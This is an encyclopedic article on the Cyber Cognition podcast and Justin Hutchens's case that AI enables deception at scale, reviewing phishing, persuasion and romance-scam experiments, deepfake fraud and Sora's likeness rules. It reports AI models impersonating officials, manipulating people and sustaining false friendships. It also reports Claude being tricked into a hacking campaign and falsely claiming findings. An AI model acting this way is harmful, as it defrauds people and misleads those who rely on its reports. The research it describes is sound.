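# The Cyber Cognition podcast: Justin Hutchens and Len Noe on AI, deception and security

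## The podcast, its hosts and its episodes

*Cyber Cognition* is a podcast about artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and the future of technology. Justin Hutchens, a security researcher who goes by "Hutch", started it alone in 2023. Len Noe, a hacker who has eleven microchips in his hands and arms, became permanent co-host in 2024. Both men have worked professionally breaking into systems, with the owners' permission, to find weak points. Several episodes discuss a worry from that work, that machines can now carry out deception that used to require a human con artist.

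Some of the hosts' terms need defining. Social engineering means getting into a system or account by manipulating the people who have access to it. The manipulator usually uses a pretext, a false identity and story that win the target's trust, such as posing as a help-desk technician who needs a password. A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to produce language in response to language; the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known examples. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that convincingly shows a person saying or doing something they did not. In *Adversarial AI's Advance* (2024), an interview for the security company CyberArk's podcast, Hutchens described an employee of a multinational firm in Hong Kong who joined a video call with several colleagues, all of them deepfakes, and wired out about $25 million on their instructions. Hutchens uses "adversarial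 AI" to mean attackers' malicious use of AI, whereas machine-learning researchers more often use "adversarial" for attacks on AI systems themselves.

### The hosts

Hutchens came to computing through philosophy. In ITSPmagazine's *Introducing 'Cyber Cognition Podcast'*, the episode that launched the show, he recalled studying symbolic logic at the University of Houston while working nights as a customer service manager at Walmart. A customer with a background in technology saw his logic textbook, asked about a problem in it and rewrote it as computer code. Hutchens then took a help-desk job at an early provider of fiber-optic home internet. When the company collapsed, close to a hundred people were looking for the same local jobs. Hutchens, who had no degree yet, joined the US Air Force.

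Hutchens began his cybersecurity career in the Air Force. He told CyberArk that he then went into private consulting and spent years in penetration testing (authorized break-ins that expose a client's weaknesses) before moving to research and development. In April 2023 he was director of security research and development at Set Solutions and taught cybersecurity for the University of Texas at Austin, according to ITSPmagazine's *Ethical Dilemmas in the Age of AI* (2023). By April 2024 he was an innovation principal at Trace3, a technology consultancy, where he tracked venture capital investment to predict which business technologies were coming and introduced clients to new products. A 2025 speaker biography, *Justin Hutchens*, lists the same post and master's degrees in information systems and business administration.

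By his own account, he began working with AI about a decade before the podcast, with models that he hoped would make him rich through day trading. He then turned to language models and their security risks, and was working with early GPT models before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He is a practitioner who has built attack tools, and his forecasts draw more on that experience than on academic research.

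Noe's Sessionize speaker profile, *Len Noe HaCkEr_213*, describes him as a "Black/Grey Hat Hacker" before 2001, meaning he broke into systems illegally or without clear permission. In a late 2025 interview, he told the online magazine CanvasRebel that he had been a cybercriminal and had spent years in motorcycle club culture before he turned to legitimate security work. He said he had the chips implanted because people were theorizing about the security of implanted technology, but very few were willing to try it on themselves. He lost friends and some family relationships over the decision, and extremist websites attacked him for it. It also made him a regular at security conferences and the subject of a documentary, *I Am Machine*, which premiered in 2025.

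During the 2024 episodes, Noe was a "technical evangelist" at CyberArk, a job that combines research with public speaking for the company. Palo Alto Networks (2026), a larger security company, completed its purchase of CyberArk on February 11, 2026, and it is unclear whether Noe moved there with the rest of CyberArk. His Sessionize profile still listed him at CyberArk in July 2026, but speakers write those profiles themselves and often don't update them for years. In the CanvasRebel interview, he called himself a research engineer and penetration tester and named no employer. Silicon Valley ISSA's *February 2026 Event* (2026), a security association's invitation to a screening of the documentary, lists him as "Technical Evangelist" without naming a company.

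Hutchens and Noe have each written a book, but they have not written one together. Their books are easy to confuse because Wiley published both and the show promoted both. In *The Language of Deception: Weaponizing Next Generation AI*, released at the end of 2023, Hutchens argues that machines able to speak human language can use it to exploit people. Noe's *Human Hacked: My Life and Lessons as the World's First Augmented Ethical Hacker*, released in autumn 2024, is about his implants and the life that led to them.

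### From AI to "futurism"

Hutchens and Noe met through another podcast, *Ready, Set, Secure*, which Hutchens co-hosted at the time. Hutchens told CyberArk in April 2024 that he had known Noe for three or four years, so they met around 2020 or 2021. Noe and a CyberArk colleague, Andy Thompson, came on the show to promote a training event named "Attack & Defend", and the conversation turned to Noe's implants. Hutchens and his co-host were fascinated and invited Noe back for an episode on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend their bodies and minds. Hutchens and Noe kept in touch at conferences.

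*Cyber Cognition* began in mid-2023 on the podcast network of ITSPmagazine, an online publication about technology and society. The opening voiceover described it as a show about artificial intelligence with a "biological, sentient and mostly rational human host". Hutchens told the network's founders, Sean Martin and Marco Ciappelli, that he wanted to keep listeners up to date with machine learning and examine how it affects culture, mental health and the way people treat one another. He thought the damage had started well before chatbots, with targeted advertising and feeds that deliver constant small hits of gratification.

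Hutchens's first episode was about the ELIZA effect, people's tendency to credit a conversational program with understanding or feeling. It is named after a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. The program followed simple rules, yet its users felt they were dealing with more than a mechanism. In 2023 Hutchens considered modern language models to be only "statistical engines" too, but so much better at imitating intelligence and emotion that the illusion is far stronger. He objected even to everyday talk of a machine that "knows" or "thinks", because it feeds the illusion. His worry about attackers grows out of people's susceptibility to this illusion.

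Noe first appeared as a guest on November 15, 2023, in an episode on transhumanism. Shortly before the new year, he and Hutchens announced in ITSPmagazine's *Cyber Cognition Upgrade* that he would stay as permanent co-host. Hutchens had built the show around technology at the "bleeding edge", and he found it hard to think of anyone closer to that edge than Noe, who had technology implanted in his own body.

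The podcast's subject widened when it became a co-hosted show. The new description on ITSPmagazine's *Cyber Cognition Podcast* page no longer mentions artificial intelligence. It describes humanity and technology growing together, and the social, political and philosophical consequences. A few months later, CyberArk asked Hutchens what the show focused on, and he summed it up as "futurism", meaning the general direction of technology, including bioengineering and transhumanism as well as AI.

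Around the end of 2024, the hosts moved to their own feed, which they named The Cyber Cognition Podcast (2024). Its description again includes artificial intelligence, alongside cybersecurity, transhumanism and "other trends".

### Format and episodes

A typical co-hosted episode in 2024 ran for 40 minutes to an hour and opened with three or four news stories before the main topic. For example, the notes for the episode on hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with apparent confidence, list three items under "News": a pocket-sized AI assistant from the company Rabbit, a research paper on self-driving cars, and OpenAI's removal of its ban on military uses. The "Deep Dive" section lists lawyers who filed ChatGPT's invented legal citations in court, a factual error in Google's advertisement for its chatbot Bard, and the many worthless AI-written reports sent to programs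 that pay hackers for finding software flaws. News stories in other episodes ranged from exploding pagers in Lebanon to an "AI Jesus" hearing confessions in a Swiss church.

Guests came mostly from the security business, and many had work to present. Winn Schwartau, Perry Carpenter and Ted Harrington each had a book, and Chris Glanden had a documentary. The conversations are informed but involve little hard questioning, and the notes list no guest whose role was to dispute the hosts' view of the danger.

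The table sorts the known episodes by theme. The 2023 dates come from the network's dated lists, including ITSPmagazine's list for that autumn and the video list beside ITSPmagazine's *Exploitation of Humans by AI Assistants* (2023). The 2024 months are estimates based on the news stories each episode covered, because the notes in ITSPmagazine's *Cyber Cognition* listing have no exact dates. The 2025 dates come from Audible.

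| Theme | ITSPmagazine series | Independent series |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and elections | *Elections and Political Stability* (June 2024); *The Art & Science of Metawar*, with Winn Schwartau (about December 2024) | *Deep Fakes and Digital Deception*, with Perry Carpenter and Mason Amadeus (January 21, 2025); *SORA 2* (October 9, 2025) |
| Identity and privacy | *Privacy in the Digital Age* (March 2024); *The Future of Identity* (April 2024) | |
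| Human augmentation | *Transhumanism*, with Noe as guest (November 15, 2023); *The Pursuit of Immortality* (February 2024); *Human Hacked* (November 2024) | *Transhumanism* (February 19, 2025) |
| Machines that seem human | The ELIZA effect (2023); *The Dawn of Conscious Machines*, with Jeremie Harris (October 13, 2023); *Crossing the Uncanny Valley* (May 2024) | *The Rise of Conscious Machines*, with Jeremie Harris (January 27, 2025) |
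| AI risk and reliability | *Superalignment* (August 6, 2023); *Hallucinations* (January 2024); *90 Seconds to Midnight* (February 2024) | *Bots Behaving Badly* (June 30, 2025) |
| Economics, law and geopolitics | *Post-AGI Economics* (September 2024) | *China, DeepSeek, and AI Geopolitics* (February 7, 2025); *Intellectual Property in the Age of AI*, with Kyle Gililland (April 16, 2025) |
| Hacking | *Is APT a Lie?*, with Amar Sonik (about August 2024) | *Think Like a Hacker*, with Ted Harrington (April 28, 2025) |
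| Technology and society | *Idiocracy* (about February 2024); *Ethics and Technology* (April 2024); *BarCode and Inhuman*, with Chris Glanden (November 2024) | |

Some episode titles use terms that need explaining. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend, and "superalignment" is the same work for systems more capable than people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled hacking group, often backed by a government, that stays inside a network for a long time. Sora 2 is a video generator from OpenAI, and DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company.

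Since Noe became co-host, deception has been the main subject of only a few episodes, four of the 22 in the table from January 2024 onward. It also comes up in others, such as when an episode on identity checks deals with impostors. Hutchens makes his full argument about AI and manipulation in his book and in interviews elsewhere. The podcast discusses that argument alongside related subjects such as implants, jobs, elections and the control of advanced AI.

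The two conversations with Jeremie Harris, who runs the AI-risk firm Gladstone AI, are almost certainly the same recording. The notes to the 2025 version give October 2023 as the recording date, and it is 17 minutes shorter than the original. At least one of the independent episodes is therefore older than its date suggests and was recorded before Noe became co-host.

As of spring 2026, the independent feed had ten episodes, eight of which are in the table. The other two are the oldest, from before January 21, 2025. At least one must date from 2024, when the feed began. Their titles and subjects remain unidentified, and either could be another reissue. Episodes have also become less frequent, with seven between January and June 2025, then one in October. In June 2026, Audible's Japanese listing for the podcast still had that October episode, on Sora 2, as the latest. Neither host seems to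 have announced an end to the show, and the February 2026 screening invitation still listed Noe as its co-host.

### What the public can read

Most of *Cyber Cognition* exists only as sound and video. The main exception is the 2023 introduction, for which ITSPmagazine published a software-generated transcript. The software turned "ELIZA" into "Luisa" and "Elisa", so the transcript's exact wording needs to be treated with some care. For the co-hosted episodes of 2024 and the eight identified independent ones, the written record is notes ranging from one sentence to a paragraph with links. The notes show what the hosts discussed and which news stories they drew on, but rarely what either man concluded or whether they agreed.

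Hutchens's interviews elsewhere supply some of the detail missing from the episode notes. The CyberArk interview has a full transcript, in which he explains his views on social engineering, automated hacking and defense at much greater length than any episode notes do. Noe worked for CyberArk at the time and had introduced Hutchens to the program, but he took no part in the interview, so the views in it are Hutchens's alone.

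## The case that AI can deceive people at scale

An attacker can get into a computer system by exploiting a flaw in the software or by manipulating someone who already has access. Hutchens thinks manipulation usually works better, because even a well-secured system has users who can let an outsider in. But manipulation used to be slow. He told CyberArk that an automated script can probe hundreds of servers in seconds, whereas a social engineer has to win each target's trust before exploiting it. *The Language of Deception* is about what happens when a language model talks to the targets instead.

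Hutchens first saw how well manipulation works when he fell victim to it. In ITSPmagazine's *Book*, an interview from late 2023, he recalled bragging in his last year of high school about having a Gmail account, which then required an invitation. A girl he was dating chatted with him at a party about the pets they had grown up with. The next day he could not log in, because she had used the name of his first pet to answer his security question and reset the password. He already knew something about hacking but had never thought of himself as a vulnerability.

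### Hacking people through language

Hackers have long broken into machines by learning the protocols that machines use to communicate. A hacker attacking a website, for example, studies the exchange between browser and server, which ordinary visitors don't see, and alters it until the server does something its designers never intended. In the first chapter of *The Language of Deception*, Hutchens argues that machines can exploit people in the same way now that they can use human language. He concludes that "the era when machines will hack humans is upon us."

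The analogy is limited because a story that fools one person may not fool another, whereas a protocol attack that works on one unpatched server will generally work on the next. The reversal explains how a machine could try to manipulate people, but experiments are needed to find out how often it would succeed.

Hutchens gave CyberArk two reasons to expect language models to be good at building rapport. One is the attention mechanism, which calculates how much each word in a passage bears on every other word. Because the model makes these comparisons in parallel, a passing remark that a human listener might miss can still shape its reply. The other is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the answers people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that resonate with them, so this training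 makes a chatbot both more pleasant to use and better at creating an illusion of emotional connection.

The argument from feedback is the more convincing of the two, because feedback training directly increases whatever wins people's approval, including charm. Attention helps a model keep track of a long conversation, but models also use it to translate washing-machine manuals, and nothing about the mechanism specifically makes them charming.

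Giving a model a false identity has also become easier. Hutchens found it hard work to keep GPT-3, the predecessor of ChatGPT, in a false role, but later models needed only plain instructions. In early 2024, on Chris Glanden's security podcast Barcode, he described three demonstrations in which GPT-4 posed as a help-desk technician, a Social Security official and a supplier whose bank details had changed. According to Hutchens, the model appealed to authority and did small kindnesses that invite a favor in return, although nobody had told it to. The demonstrations show that a model can carry on a manipulative conversation, but they don't measure how many real targets would give in.

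Sean Martin, who interviewed Hutchens for ITSPmagazine, asked whether it matters if the scammer is a person or a machine. Hutchens answered that it doesn't matter to the individual victim but does matter to society, because fraud has always been limited by the number of people willing to commit it. Criminals who automate the conversation can expand as far as they can pay for computing. His argument therefore holds even if the machine is only a mediocre con artist, as long as it is cheap to run.

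### The dating-site experiment

Hutchens tried the idea long before language models worked well. In a project he began in 2014, he put simple rule-based chatbots on free dating sites, where people expect personal questions from strangers. The chatbots made small talk and tried to learn the answers to common account-recovery questions, much as his girlfriend had done. He presented the work at the hacker conference ToorCon in October 2016, in a talk listed as *OkStupid and Plenty of Phish*.

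They succeeded "maybe generally less than five percent of the time," he told CyberArk. He told Barcode the rate was about 5%, in chats of 10 to 20 exchanges. He thinks people fell for such crude programs because they wanted to connect with someone. He later told ITSPmagazine that experimenting on thousands of people without their consent was probably wrong. When he returned to the idea with GPT-3, he did not use the result on the public.

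Hutchens argues that even a 5% success rate is alarming, because a program that talks to thousands of people could still compromise hundreds of accounts. That is right if each person has a real conversation with the program, since 5% of 4,000 conversations is 200 accounts. But most strangers ignore a first message. If only one person in ten replies, 4,000 contacts produce 400 conversations and 20 compromised accounts. Attackers would also fail to get into some of those accounts today, because many services now require a second proof of identity, which was much less common at the time.

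The lower figure weakens Hutchens's estimate more than his argument. The operator would need 40,000 contacts to get back to 200 accounts. A person working alone couldn't manage that, but a program could, at little extra cost, until the dating site noticed and blocked it.

### The ELIZA effect and the question of consciousness

The show's first episode was about the ELIZA effect. Hutchens told ITSPmagazine, when explaining the effect, that modern models still follow rules, as the 1960s chatbot ELIZA did, but that people now write a system that derives the rules from training data instead of writing the rules themselves. He complained that even well-educated people had begun to speak of the models as conscious.

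Hutchens is less dismissive of language models in his book, published later the same year, than when he called them "statistical engines." He describes a model's individual calculations as statistical but calls their combined result "certainly far more than just statistics," though probably not alive or conscious. He came closest to reconciling the two views in an interview about the book, where he said that a language model is an autocomplete engine, but that completing text well at large scale produces something akin to an understanding of how words relate logically.

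His argument about fraud holds on either view. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, its central claim is that the danger comes from the "semblance of sentience" rather than sentience itself. The reviewer faults Hutchens for neglecting the good that language models can do in fields such as medicine and education. That is a reasonable complaint about the book's balance, but it doesn't weaken the claim about deception.

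Hutchens's targets on the dating sites thought they were talking to a person, so ordinary trust between people was enough to fool them. The ELIZA effect does not quite describe this, because ELIZA's users felt understood even though they knew they were typing to a program. The effect matters more when someone knowingly confides in a chatbot, but Hutchens considers machines that pass as people the bigger risk.

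In the October 2023 episode *The Dawn of Conscious Machines*, Hutchens and Jeremie Harris discussed whether AI has or could ever have consciousness, sentience or free will, drawing on quantum physics, metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. ITSPmagazine's episode notes open with the question "Have we created life?" They do not include either man's conclusions.

### Experiments with phishing

Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that lure people into clicking a link or giving up information. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to its recipient. Spear phishing is a good test of Hutchens's case because it is social engineering that once took time and skill.

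For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, and randomly assigned them to four kinds of email. Emails from an AI tool that researched each person online and wrote the message without human help got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts. The click rate was 56% for AI emails that a person had helped refine and 12% for an ordinary phishing email. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same rates.

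The tie between AI and experts is less informative than it looks because each group had only about 25 people, which puts the margin of error on 54% at roughly 20 percentage points either way. The comparison was also uneven, since the experts wrote one email for their whole group, based on a few shared facts, while the AI wrote each person a separate email about their own projects and interests. The participants had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

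In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on 7,741 university employees. Of the 3,310 who were sent AI-personalized emails, 330 (10%) clicked. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalized emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each and using the same information the models had, and 24 people clicked.

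In this experiment, a human expert did more than twice as well as the AI. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates, but it also let the emails past its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on. The researchers used freely downloadable models on their own hardware and made little effort to optimize them. They regard their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

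In generic emails, fluent writing alone gave the models no advantage over a competent human template. This qualifies another of Hutchens's claims to CyberArk, that the bad grammar and spelling that used to give scams away have gone. Personalization made the difference, though people with the most information about themselves online clicked least often. When given a long profile, the models tended to paraphrase and drift from the details, which made the emails vaguer.

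AI writes phishing emails far more cheaply than a person can. Czybik and colleagues estimated that each AI-written email cost about three cents, or 30 cents per click at a 10% click rate. In an eight-hour day, their researcher could have written about 68 emails by hand and expected 16 clicks. A single graphics processor, taking about 45 seconds per email, could have produced 640 emails and 64 clicks in the same time, and an attacker can rent more processors. This is very close to Hutchens's prediction that AI would be a worse manipulator than a person but would succeed through volume. Heiding and colleagues modeled the economics of phishing and estimated that AI could make campaigns with large audiences up to 50 times more profitable.

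In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic than genuine phishing samples (4.17 against 3.77). The more personalized an AI email seemed, the less suspicious they found it, which may help explain why personalization works. The study measured opinions about emails, though, and people may behave differently with their own inboxes.

Models can also help people defending against phishing. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 15%, which would be too high for an office that receives thousands of emails a day.

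### Persuasion and trust

Hutchens is more worried about conversations in which a machine gradually talks someone into a bad decision than about quick actions like clicking a link. The evidence on gradual persuasion is more mixed.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz experiment with 1,242 people. Some took the quiz for a reward, while others earned money by persuading quiz takers in a live chat to choose a particular answer, right or wrong. Another group of quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader. When the aim was to mislead, quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time with Claude and 35% of the time with a paid human. Those shares include people who would have got the question wrong anyway, but Claude's misleading arguments lowered accuracy compared with taking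 the quiz alone.

Claude's advantage faded over repeated rounds as people discovered that its advice was unreliable. That is easier to discover in a quiz than in a scam. Investment scammers, for example, often show their victims fake profits, which seem to confirm the lie and replace the feedback that might expose it.

The advantage disappears across a wider set of experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, including an earlier version of the quiz experiment. It found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardized effect of 0.02, where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small). Results varied widely between studies, and the newest model in any of them was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. But even if AI is still only as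 persuasive as people on average, that would be enough for Hutchens's argument, because one model can hold thousands of conversations at once.

Only one of these experiments tested the slow building of trust that Hutchens considered the bottleneck. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court people online for weeks before steering them into fake investments. They asked 22 volunteers to text with two partners every day for a week, without telling them that one partner was an AI. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. One volunteer described the AI as "almost addictive," and the volunteers overall reported trusting it more than the human and sent it most of their messages.

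The gap is striking, but the experiment was small and the human partners were a weak comparison. They were university staff with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular jobs, whereas professional scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some volunteers may simply have found more useful. Still, the AI kept up a false friendship for a week with people who did not know it was an AI, and many of them then did what it asked.

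### Fraud that needs no AI

The best objection to Hutchens's case is that much fraud does not involve AI, and official figures rarely show how much of the damage AI causes. According to Heiding and colleagues, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023, which is a rise of about 160%, not the "over 200%" they state. Capable chatbots were not widely available for most of that period, since ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. Even the 2023 total does not show how many of the messages were written by AI.

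Gressel and colleagues provide better evidence for the objection. They interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. Hutchens had argued that fraud is limited by the number of people willing to take part, but the gangs got around that limit by forcing trafficked people to work. Insiders said this labor was still cheaper than paying for a model to run the conversations. Senior staff took over when it was time to take the money, because the gangs considered that stage too important to leave to a machine.

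But from late 2024 the same interviews included questions about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies to victims. AI's role is obvious in a case like the Hong Kong video call, but a victim who receives a message polished by ChatGPT will report an ordinary scam. Official figures can therefore miss AI's role, whether it is large or small.

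The work also looks easy to automate. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and building trust with them over text. Gressel and colleagues expect models to take over more of this work as prices fall and police raids make the compounds harder to run. At the time of their interviews, they had heard of automated first messages but not of any scam that a model ran from start to finish. So far, evidence from real crime supports a narrower version of Hutchens's claim, in which AI lets each scammer reach more people in more languages while humans keep control of the money.

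### The hacking forecast

Hutchens also expected language models to become good at technical hacking. In April 2024 he told CyberArk that they could already attack systems on their own at the level of a "script kiddie," a novice who relies on other people's tools. He thought they might well become "highly powerful hacking machines" by GPT-5 or GPT-6. He had gone further on Barcode a few months earlier, raising the possibility that within two to three years AI could act fully autonomously at the level of the most advanced hacking groups.

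The forecast made to CyberArk has held up well. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations, and that the model had done 80 to 90% of the work. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

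The 2025 campaign fell short of the full autonomy Hutchens had discussed on Barcode. People chose the targets and approved the key decisions, only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found things it had not. The campaign also complicates the book's picture of machines hacking people through language, because the attackers deceived Claude into cooperating by posing as legitimate security testers.

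## Deepfakes, stolen identities and the loss of trust in evidence

Several co-hosted episodes extend the concern in *The Language of Deception* from conversation to faces and voices, which people use to recognize one another and to judge what really happened. A scammer who can imitate a particular person's face and voice doesn't have to build trust from nothing, because the victim already trusts the person being imitated.

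### The Hong Kong video call

The victim of the 2024 fraud that Hutchens described to CyberArk was Arup, an engineering and design firm that worked on the Sydney Opera House. He said it was headquartered in Hong Kong, but Arup is based in London and has an office in Hong Kong. Hong Kong police announced the case in February 2024 without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

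According to the South China Morning Post (SCMP), the fraud began with a phishing message to an employee in the finance department of the firm's Hong Kong office. The sender posed as the firm's chief financial officer, who worked in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but his doubts faded after he joined a video conference where the other people looked and sounded like colleagues he knew. Dezeen, an architecture magazine, reported that he made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The transfers totaled HK$200 million, which Fortune (2024) converted to $25.6 million. He discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

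Police said the scammers cloned the real executives' voices using video and audio found on YouTube. The scammers recorded the deepfakes in advance, and the fake colleagues never had a conversation with the employee (HKFP, 2024).

Hutchens brought up the Arup case while warning that people may soon hold a full conversation with a machine without realizing it. But the Arup employee watched a recording, and a simple question to the finance chief might have exposed it. The case is better evidence that even a quite limited fake can work on someone who expects to see his boss.

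Hutchens concluded that almost anyone could be fooled and that people should stop relying on visible flaws. He said AI-made images had mangled fingers a year earlier, but by April 2024 the best ones were nearly indistinguishable from photographs. He thought voices were improving in the same way and that video would soon catch up. He wanted companies to teach staff to ask what a message is meant to achieve and whether they trust its origin. But the Arup employee had been suspicious of the message and dropped his suspicion after seeing familiar faces.

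### Voices and faces as proof of identity

The notes to *The Future of Identity*, from April 2024, describe a discussion of Social Security numbers, passwords, biometrics and authentication implants, which relate to Noe's own chips. Hutchens gave CyberArk his view of biometrics the same month.

A system can check who someone is by something they know, such as a password, something they have, such as a security token, or something they are, such as a fingerprint, face or voice. Hutchens called the last kind, known as biometrics, the "Rolls-Royce of authentication" because thieves could steal a password or token but had great difficulty copying physical traits. He thought AI was ending that advantage.

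Some banks verify callers by comparing their voices with stored measurements of the customer's voice and accepting a close enough match. A voice-cloning program can produce such a match from recordings of the customer. The customer can replace a stolen password but not a copied voice, and many people's voices and faces are already online, as those of Arup's executives were.

Hutchens offered this as a forecast, saying that voice authentication "may very soon be cracked" and that facial recognition could follow. He cited no tests of either. The one piece of research he mentioned, which *The Future of Identity* also covered, was about fingerprints. He overstated its result when he said researchers had recreated fingerprints from the sound of a finger moving across a touch screen. The attack, called PrintListener, used the sound to infer the general pattern of a print and then generated artificial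 prints that were more likely to match. At the strictest security setting, it matched a complete fingerprint within five attempts about 9% of the time.

His forecast is most convincing for remote identity checks. A caller sends a bank only sound, which a program can generate. But to unlock a phone that uses face recognition, an impostor would have to steal the phone as well as imitate its owner.

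Hutchens assumes that criminals already have his personal data. He has therefore locked his credit file at each American credit bureau, so that even someone with his Social Security number would have to pass further checks to borrow in his name.

He recommended that companies watch how an account is used after someone logs in. He expected intruders who took over an employee's account to question Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that can draw on a company's documents. A ransomware gang might ask it where the backups are, and a fraudster might ask how the company makes payments. A language model could review those conversations and flag suspicious ones. Both precautions can still work after an impostor has passed an identity check, although the second would require employers to monitor their staff's questions.

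### Elections and the liar's dividend

The June 2024 episode *Elections and Political Stability* turned from private fraud to public life. According to ITSPmagazine's notes, it covered the challenges that advancing technology poses to election integrity. The news stories included a security company's work to combat the impersonation of candidates, a viral fake video about head transplants, and Scarlett Johansson's possible legal action against OpenAI.

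A fake recording can seriously harm someone outside national politics. Perry Carpenter, a guest on the show in January 2025, has described the case of an American school principal who seemed to make racist remarks in a recording that a disgruntled employee had faked. Carpenter said the principal got his job back, but only after an investigation and a wave of abuse on social media.

Deepfakes also help people deny what real recordings show them doing. A politician filmed taking a bribe can say that AI made the film, and the claim becomes easier to believe as fakes improve. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. The public only has to know that deepfakes exist for the liar to benefit. The hosts' October 2025 episode on the video generator Sora 2 covered "plausible deniability", a broader term for being able to deny something because nobody can prove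 otherwise.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of real political scandals, followed by made-up responses in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The false denials won back support when people had read about the scandal, and worked better than apologizing or staying silent, but they were largely ineffective when people had seen the scandal on video.

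The hosts were therefore right to worry about deniability, but these experiments found little of it for video, which is what Sora 2 produces. The experiments took place before ordinary people could make convincing video on a phone, so denials may be more believable now.

### Sora 2 and the licensing of identity

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025, with an app for sharing the videos it made. Nine days later, in *SORA 2*, Hutchens and Noe discussed its potential for misuse, the risks to people's image, its effects on copyright and "identity licensing".

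Identity licensing means letting others use one's face and voice on agreed terms, which might include payment, limits on what the imitation may do and a right to withdraw. An actor could license their likeness much as a songwriter licenses a song.

Sora had a simple version of this, without payment. At launch, users could generate videos of a real person only if that person had submitted a verified recording of themselves, called a "cameo", according to Newsio (2025). In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that people could decide who used their likeness, see every video that included it and withdraw permission at any time. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul opened his cameo to everyone.

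The rules soon drew objections. The family of Martin Luther King Jr. complained about videos of him, and OpenAI agreed to let representatives of dead public figures ask it to stop the use of those figures' likenesses. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reports that the company also strengthened its protections for living performers after Sora imitated the actor Bryan Cranston without permission. MPR News (2025) reported that United Talent Agency demanded control and compensation for its clients. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article on the University of Miami Law Review's site, criticizes OpenAI for leaving individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and request removals.

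On March 23, 2026, OpenAI described a looser rule in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Users could make videos from photographs of other people if they attested that those people had consented. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to these videos than to cameos, but it relied on the uploader's statement that the people had consented, whereas a cameo came from the person it depicted.

The rule had little time to have an effect. The next day OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, which was using a lot of computing power during a shortage, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI also wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney, according to Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026). The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the closing date for the service that let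 other companies build on the model.

Sora may return in another form. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported on talks to hand the technology to a start-up whose founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sora's former research head, Bill Peebles. The founders want to turn Sora into a professional filmmaking tool. The two sides had not settled terms, according to *OpenAI Reportedly Plans to "Revive" Sora* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report.

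Identity licensing can settle what companies and law-abiding users owe the people they imitate. It does little against fraud, because scammers can use a different video generator without getting a license.

### Teaching people to doubt

In *Deep Fakes and Digital Deception*, Hutchens and Noe discussed "cognitive defenses" with Carpenter and Mason Amadeus, who together host a podcast about AI fakery. The episode's notes don't define the phrase, but Carpenter explained his approach in another interview, Cyber Crime Junkies' *Perry Carpenter's New Book Maps Every Way Deepfakes Attack You*. He advises people to ask why a piece of media reached them, what story it tells, what emotion it provokes and what it is meant to make them do or believe. He also suggests they make a few deepfakes themselves to learn how a manipulator thinks.

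Carpenter has built scam chatbots to study how deception works. The bots give victims innocent explanations for technical flaws. A bot mentions a faulty headset at the start of the call if the audio is likely to glitch, and blames an old computer if it answers slowly. A frightened person is even less likely to notice these flaws, since few people know how a relative sounds after a car crash. Carpenter thinks experts do the public a disservice when they recommend checking the fingers in a picture or asking a caller to wave a hand in front of their face, because the advice soon goes out of date and leaves people overconfident.

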